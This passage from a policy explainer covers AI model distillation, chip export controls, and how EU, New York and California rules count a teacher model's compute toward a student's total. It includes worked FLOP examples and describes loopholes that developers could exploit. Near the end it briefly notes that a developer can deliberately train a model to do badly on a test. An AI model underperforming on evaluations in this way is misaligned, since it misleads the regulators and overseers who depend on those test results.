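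If Lambert and Millidge are right, the copies should end up performing similarly once reinforcement learning has run long enough, and the frontier text should mainly shorten the early part of training. If the American agencies are right, the first copy should instead keep a large lead on a broad range of tests. Only the difference in savings between frontier and open teachers depends on access to closed models, so a large difference there would also matter.

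Existing experiments cover parts of this design. DeepSeek compared imitation with reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5-32B but didn't combine the two, and it used its own model as the teacher. The OpenThoughts team compared several teachers but used small students and didn't apply reinforcement learning afterwards. To rule out accidental training on other models' outputs, researchers would also need a base model pretrained only on web pages from before late 2022, when ChatGPT's answers began to spread online.

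A frontier company could run this test most easily, and Anthropic has unpublished results on part of it. To estimate how much compute a whole company saves, researchers would also need to repeat the test with smaller base models and find the smallest one that reaches the same ability with the teacher's help.

### Withholding a model or its reasoning

When the leading developer keeps its best model private, other developers have to learn from the best model on sale, so they save compute only on abilities that the leader has already released. Anthropic reports no distillation attempts against its Mythos models, which the general public can't use.

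Hiding the reasoning traces is a less drastic step. OpenAI hid o1's traces from the start, Google later stopped showing Gemini's, and Anthropic now summarises Claude's reasoning. Lambert thinks a frontier model's answers would be very hard to train on without the traces. A developer can still use the bare answers as an answer key for rejection sampling on its own model.

This means the follower has to do part of the computation on its own chips, and it doesn't help with problems the follower's model never solves. Hiding the traces therefore reduces the compute savings most on the hardest problems, where a frontier teacher is most useful.

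Open models are a partial substitute for closed ones because anyone can run them and read their traces. American developers use them too. Fortune reports that Thinking Machines used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate some of the early training data for its Inkling model. Lambert suggests that open models may be easier to learn from than closed ones. If so, a follower cut off from closed models loses only the difference between learning from them and learning from open ones. That difference could grow over time if open models themselves depend on text from closed ones.

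An early report, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026), cites an unnamed person familiar with the matter who says safeguards against distillation partly caused a delay to Z.AI's next large model, GLM-5.5. The company had planned to release it in November 2026. One anonymous account can't show how much of the delay the safeguards caused, but it fits the view that some developers had come to rely on text from frontier models.

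### What this means for chip export controls

The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China partly to limit how much compute Chinese developers have. Training on the outputs of frontier models weakens those limits, because a developer benefits from a model trained on chips it could not buy. If Epoch AI's estimate is right, a tenfold advantage in compute gives the leading developer a much smaller advantage in ability.

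The developer also uses the teacher's provider's compute to generate the text. Interconnects notes that some Chinese companies have more money than they can spend on chips, so paying for another company's model is one of their few ways to get more compute. Suppose the teacher uses 100 billion parameters for each token. Generating 400 billion tokens, the upper estimate from February, would take 8 × 10²² FLOP, or about 2% of the compute used to pretrain DeepSeek-V3. Generating the upper estimate from September's counts would take 9.5 × 10²³ FLOP, more than a quarter of DeepSeek-V3's pretraining compute, though that total is spread over five companies.

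Anthropic argues that this strengthens the case for export controls. It says observers who credit Chinese progress to clever engineering wrongly conclude that the controls have failed, and that developers still need advanced chips to exploit the text on a large scale. Interconnects argues that restricting chips would do far more than restricting distillation, which it considers almost impossible to stop completely. They disagree about how much the text contributes but agree that chips matter, because reinforcement learning, experiments and serving customers all take compute that a teacher's answers can't replace.

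A US licensing rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 is meant to restrict Chinese companies' access to large amounts of computing power from advanced American chips in overseas data centres. People familiar with Moonshot told The Business Times that the company expects the gap between major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses that access entirely. Z.AI's launch could slip into 2027 for the same reason. Because the chip rule followed soon after tighter safeguards on American models, later delays alone won't be enough to tell which had the larger effect.

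## How laws count compute when a model learns from another

Export controls limit how much compute a developer can get. Other laws use the compute behind a model to decide whether its developer must test it for dangerous abilities, report serious incidents or protect it from theft. These laws need a rule for how much of a teacher's compute counts toward the student's total. The total for DeepSeek's 8-billion-parameter student ranges from 2.6 × 10²¹ to 5.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, depending on what the rule includes.

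### Why laws use compute

Lawmakers want to identify the most capable models before release, when nobody outside the company has tested them. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study by outside experts for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, explains why compute suits this purpose. A developer can estimate compute before training starts, and a third party such as a cloud provider may be able to check the figure without seeing trade secrets. Compute also rises with spending, so a high threshold spares small companies. Most importantly, it correlates with general ability. Across 231 language models, those trained with more compute tended to predict text better.

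Compute predicts individual skills less well, and training on synthetic data weakens the link further. Erben and colleagues cite a 1.3-billion-parameter model whose score on the school maths problems in GSM8K rose from 45% to 68% after fine-tuning on synthetic data, with about 2% more compute. They add that small models still seem to lack the flexible reasoning of larger ones across many subjects.

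A compute threshold can separate similar models, including two discussed earlier. The EU generally treats a model as general-purpose if it can generate language and took more than 10²³ FLOP to train. Alibaba's Qwen3-0.6B, pretrained on 36 trillion tokens, took about 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP, just above the threshold. PleIAs's SYNTH model is nearly the same size but took about 5.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, far below the threshold. It scored within five points of Qwen3-0.6B on PleIAs's tests.

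The 10²³ figure comes from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which call compute "an imperfect proxy" and allow exceptions in both directions. A model below this threshold still counts as general-purpose if it can competently perform a wide range of tasks.

### The European Union's count

The EU's AI Act has a higher threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. If training took more compute than this, the law presumes that the model has "high-impact capabilities", meaning abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The provider (the company that puts the model on the market) must then notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the large-scale risks it poses, report serious incidents and keep it secure. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal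 Edge, 2025) explains that a provider can contest the presumption with evidence about what the model can do. The Commission can also designate a model trained with less compute, which places the same duties on its provider.

Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million for breaking these rules, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

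Recital 111, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, includes the compute used for activities intended to improve a model's abilities before deployment, "such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning". It doesn't mention training a teacher model. The Commission's guidelines, published on July 18, 2025, address that. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

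The guidelines start with a broad rule that providers should count all compute that contributed to the model's abilities. Paragraphs 119 to 122 then apply it to particular cases.

| Compute used for | Counts towards 10²⁵ FLOP? |
|---|---|
| Pretraining and fine-tuning the student | Yes |
| Training existing weights that the student starts from | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is not publicly accessible | Yes, including discarded outputs |
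| Generating publicly accessible synthetic data | No |
| Training a parent model used in distillation | No |
| Training a reward model | No |
| Evaluations, and experiments that only teach the researchers something | No |

The official text therefore counts the compute used to run the teacher but not the compute used to train it, even when the same company trained both models. If a teacher writes 100 answers and the developer keeps ten, the compute for all 100 counts, because the developer needed all of them to find the best ten.

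The guidelines don't specify how to count compute when a teacher scores text instead of writing it, as in logit and on-policy distillation. The broad rule seems to include the compute used for scoring, since the exception covers only the parent's training. If a court read "distillation" in its original technical sense, the exception might not cover the training of a teacher that only supplies text. But the paragraph on private synthetic data counts only the compute used to generate the data, which suggests that the Commission means to exclude the training of those teachers too.

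The Commission excludes public synthetic data because providers may be unable to tell it from other public text. This reasoning makes sense for chatbot answers scattered across the web, but less so for a labelled dataset such as SYNTH, whose makers published the compute they used.

For a model that doesn't pose systemic risk, the guidelines count only compute that directly contributes to updating its parameters. Generating synthetic data therefore shouldn't count towards the lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP, even if the data is private.

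The Commission seems to have changed its treatment of teacher models while writing the guidelines. Casper and colleagues credited the draft with counting teacher models, but the final version excludes their training. There is no good evidence of a later revision. In May 2026 the Commission's page for the *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) still gave the original date. *EU AI Act News* (2026), an update from the law firm Mayer Brown, dates the guidelines to April 2026 in one place and July 2026 in another. The year is probably a mistake, because the firm describes the same 10²³ threshold, and the Commission opened its consultation in April 2025 and published the final text that July. The firm's list of changes in the EU's 2026 amending regulation also doesn't include the compute threshold.

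### One student under different counts

Suppose a company has trained a teacher with 400 billion active parameters, using 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and uses it only internally. The company then pretrains a student with 100 billion parameters on 12 trillion tokens of web text, which takes 7.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. It then trains the student once on a trillion tokens generated by the teacher, which takes another 6 × 10²³ FLOP. The student's own training totals 7.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, below the EU's threshold.

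The company kept a quarter of the teacher's output, so the teacher generated four trillion tokens. Generating them took 2 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (4 × 10¹²), or 3.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

| Rule | Student's total (FLOP) | Above 10²⁵? |
|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines, with private synthetic data | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | Yes |
| EU guidelines, with public synthetic data | 7.8 × 10²⁴ | No |
| Erben and colleagues, for a reusable dataset | 7.8 × 10²⁴ | No |
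| Casper and colleagues, including the teacher's training | 4.1 × 10²⁶ | Yes |

In the first row, the discarded text puts the total over the threshold. If the company had kept half of the teacher's outputs, generation would have taken 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP and the total would have been 9.4 × 10²⁴, below the threshold. The student exceeds the threshold when the company keeps less than about 36% of the outputs. A company near the threshold therefore has a reason to filter its data less strictly, or to use a smaller teacher.

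A company could also lower its count by publishing the data. The guidelines exclude publicly accessible synthetic data from the count, with no stated condition on who published it or when. Publishing would give competitors a trillion tokens of good training text, so few companies would do it only to avoid the rules. But a company that already planned to release its data would get a lower count for the same model.

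A provider's estimate also only needs to be accurate to within 30%. For a student model this close to the threshold, that margin is larger than the effect of most accounting choices. A company that honestly estimates 9.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP might have used 1.2 × 10²⁵.

The rules are looser for a company that fine-tunes another developer's model. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final guidelines, explains that such a company generally becomes the provider of a new model only if it uses more than a third of the original model's compute. Creating the data for DeepSeek's 8-billion-parameter student and fine-tuning the student took about 0.15% of the compute behind its base model. A company could improve an open model's reasoning this way and stay far below the one-third threshold.

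### Counting only what belongs to one student

Erben and colleagues helped advise the Commission, but they would count synthetic data differently. They would count a computation if it directly updates the final model's parameters or creates training inputs that depend on the model's current state.

Their example is AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing itself. Choosing each move by search took about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP, more than 500 times as much as training on that move. They would count the search because the resulting positions suited that version of the program and would be much less useful for training another. On-policy distillation meets the same test because the student writes new text as it learns.

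A dataset that a teacher model generates in advance fails the test because another developer could train on the same files. Erben and colleagues therefore treat generating it like any other data preparation and leave out the compute used. They argue that auditors can't easily tell which model wrote a text, and that the compute used for each example depends on how many samples were rejected. They also don't want to treat a company that generates its own data differently from one that buys it.

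The argument about rejected samples is weak when a company generates its own data, since it can record how much text its teacher model produced, but stronger when the company buys the text. The larger problem is that recital 111 explicitly lists synthetic data generation, as Erben and colleagues acknowledge. The Commission's final rule follows the recital more closely than their rule does.

Their treatment of logit distillation doesn't quite fit their own test. They would count the compute a teacher uses to produce probabilities because they consider those probabilities specific to one student. But a frozen teacher's probabilities for a fixed set of web pages don't depend on the student. A developer can store them and use them to train several students that share a vocabulary, so by the reuse argument they resemble a dataset. On-policy distillation is a clearer case for counting.

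The difference may not matter much in practice. If the hypothetical teacher supplied probabilities for a trillion existing tokens instead of writing new ones, this would take 8 × 10²³ FLOP and bring the student's total to 8.6 × 10²⁴. The teacher's share would be about 9% of that total, and Erben and colleagues would also let developers skip detailed tracking of activities that together make up less than 20%.

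They suggest that regulators investigate models that perform unusually well for their reported compute, in case a company has under-reported. A good student model would also perform unusually well for its compute, so the check could bring it to a regulator's attention without counting the teacher's compute, even if the developer had reported everything correctly.

### Should the threshold rise?

Disagreement about the level of the threshold makes the treatment of student models more important. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the 10²⁵ figure dated from 2023 and that tens of models would probably pass it in the coming months. Experts and EU governments had asked for an update, but the Commission had not committed to one. Article 51(3), reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, lets the Commission amend the threshold as algorithms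 and hardware improve.

Erben and colleagues recommend raising the threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP, so that regulators can concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models. They recognise that better algorithms are a reason to lower it, because developers need less compute each year to reach the same ability. However, regulators can evaluate only so many models, and society may adapt to abilities that once seemed dangerous.

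If the threshold were 10²⁶ FLOP, the hypothetical student would be far below it even with all of the discarded text counted. It would exceed the threshold only if the count included its teacher's training. Erben and colleagues would rely on the Commission to designate dangerous smaller models individually. The Commission would then have to find out for itself what a student can do, whereas a provider must notify the Commission when its model meets a threshold.

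### New York's distillation clause

New York's lawmakers tried to cover student models directly in the RAISE Act, a state law on the safety of frontier models. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, the act defined a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million worth of compute. The definition also included any model that a developer made by distilling such a model, if the student's compute cost more than $5 million. Distillation, as the act defined it, included training a smaller model on a larger one's output, so the act covered imitation.

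At $2 an hour, $5 million rents an H100 chip for 2.5 million hours. Running at 15–35% of its peak speed, the chip would perform about 1.3 to 3.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP in that time. In compute terms, the threshold for student models was therefore roughly 30 to 75 times lower than the threshold for other models.

The invented student would have counted as a frontier model, because its training would cost at least $12 million and training its teacher took 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. DeepSeek-V3's R1-series teacher would not have made it a frontier model, even though V3's budget was slightly over $5 million, because the teacher took far less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Fine-tuning that costs only thousands of dollars would also have fallen outside the definition, even if it used a frontier model's answers.

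The clause avoided one of the hardest problems in counting compute, which is how to divide the teacher's training compute among its students. A student that passed the $5 million threshold counted as a frontier model because its teacher was one.

But the definition created other problems. A developer who buys answers from a closed model usually can't know whether training that model took more than 10²⁶ operations. The definition also applied to student models with abilities similar to the larger model's, so somebody would have had to test how similar they were. And because web pages now contain many chatbot answers, a developer could train on a frontier model's output by accident.

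An amendment in March 2026 removed the clause, so learning from a frontier teacher no longer brings a student model under the act if the student's own training is below the main threshold.

### California regulates the developer

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier models, also sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations. The count includes the original training run and any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes that the developer makes to an earlier model. The compute used to train a student's base model therefore counts, as it does in the EU. The rule does not mention synthetic data or a teacher's training. The invented student would not be a frontier model, because its own training takes less than a tenth of the threshold.

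The developer of the invented teacher model would still fall under SB 53 even if no customer ever used the model, because the law applies to developers that have trained a frontier model. Those with annual revenue above $500 million face stricter requirements. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, including risks from using frontier models inside the company.

But SB 53 doesn't transfer the teacher's status to the student. The company would not have to publish the report that the law requires when a developer releases a new frontier model. Another company that trained a similar student on purchased answers might have no obligations under SB 53.

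### The unreleased teacher

The EU's rules have a larger gap because they apply mainly to models that a company puts on the market. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are put on the market. A company could keep a large teacher for internal research and sell a student trained with slightly less than 10²⁵ FLOP. The teacher would fall outside the definition while it remained a research model, and its training compute would not count towards the student's total.

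This gap matters more the more ability the student gains from its teacher. If training on a teacher's outputs cuts the compute needed by a factor of five, in line with Epoch AI's tentative estimate, a student just under the threshold could have broad abilities similar to those of an ordinary model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

Few companies would train a huge teacher just to exploit this gap. They would lose the income from selling the teacher, and Busbridge and colleagues' results suggest that training a teacher for a single student wastes compute. The gap is more relevant to a company that already has an unreleased model, perhaps because it costs too much to serve to customers. That company could train a student from the model without intending to avoid any rule. The Commission could still designate the student if it recognised the student's capabilities.

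A company could also sell both models. The teacher would then have to meet the EU's requirements itself, including safety tests. This would make the student's exclusion less worrying, though tests of the teacher can't show every risk of the student, because fine-tuning may have changed how the student responds to dangerous requests.

### Counting the teacher

Casper and colleagues propose closing the gap by counting the compute a developer used to train or query a teacher model. They would also treat companies in a formal partnership as one developer. Otherwise, one partner could train the teacher and the other could release the student model with a low compute count.

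Their exemption for open resources leads to almost the opposite result from the EU's rules. For DeepSeek's 8-billion-parameter student, they would count R1 but not Alibaba's base model, while the EU would count the base model but not R1's training. The EU's count better describes the student's training history.

They also recommend separate thresholds for cost and compute, either of which could trigger regulation, so that a developer gains less by switching between human-written and model-written data. An auditor can also check the bill for purchased answers, even when the seller doesn't disclose the teacher's size.

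Erben and colleagues see two difficulties with cost thresholds: regulators would have to decide whether to include salaries and experiments, and each year the same money buys about 1.35 times as many operations as the year before. They also object to counting the compute used to train a teacher, because nobody can reliably work out how much of it contributed to the student's abilities, and developers often use several teachers. UltraFeedback, a dataset of graded answers, used 17 models, many of them closed models whose developers have not disclosed their compute.

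This second objection is strongest when the teacher models belong to other companies, as in the American accusations against Chinese developers. It is weaker for an unreleased teacher, because the company that trained it has its own records. A regulator could require companies to report their own teachers separately, without deciding how much of each teacher's compute to count toward the student's total.

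Casper and colleagues would also exempt work done only to reduce risks, such as training a model to refuse criminal requests, so that developers are not penalised for it. They would ask developers to justify each exemption. Erben and colleagues oppose judging methods by their purpose, because training meant to make a model safer can also make it more capable. For example, a student trained on a teacher's careful refusals may also get better at following instructions.

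Casper and colleagues acknowledge that full reporting takes work and could reveal sensitive information about how a company trains its models.

### The industry's narrower count

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI companies, has recommended leaving the teacher's training out of the count, which allows what Casper and colleagues call the distillation loophole. They also criticise other exclusions in the Forum's guidance or the Commission's draft, such as leaving out abandoned branches of a training run, because these can leave large parts of a project uncounted.

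Erben and colleagues agree with many of the Forum's methods and also leave out abandoned branches, which they think contribute more to general knowledge than to any one model. A company can calculate a narrow count like this from its own records, and regulators can compare the results across companies. The count is a good measure of the size of a training run, but a poor indicator of a model's ability when much of that ability came from a teacher model.

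### Testing models instead

A threshold based on test scores would avoid the question of whose compute to count. A student that could do something dangerous would fall under the rules whether it learned from web pages, a public dataset or an unreleased teacher.

Erben and colleagues raise several objections to relying on test scores. Scores change with the wording of prompts, and a developer can deliberately train a model to do badly on a test. Nobody can test a model before it exists, so a regulator would get less warning than with compute. The tested version might also differ from the one customers use.

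Student models add another difficulty, because training on a teacher's outputs often improves some skills much more than others. A threshold based on mathematics tests alone would place Microsoft's phi-4 among much larger models, even though it recalls facts poorly. Erben and colleagues suggest combining many tests, which would help measure general ability but could hide a student's strength in one dangerous subject. Regulators worried about biological weapons or cyberattacks would need separate tests for each.

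A threshold based on company revenue, like the higher tier in SB 53, is harder to avoid through distillation because changing the training data doesn't change a company's income. It also suits companies that release many related models. Casper and colleagues note that policymakers may prefer to regulate developers or families of models, since repeating the same requirements for nearly identical models could be impractical.

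However, a developer's revenue is weak evidence of what a particular model can do. A start-up with almost no income could fine-tune an open base model on a frontier model's answers and release a student model with dangerous skills. A revenue threshold would miss that company, and so would a compute threshold if the base model were small enough.
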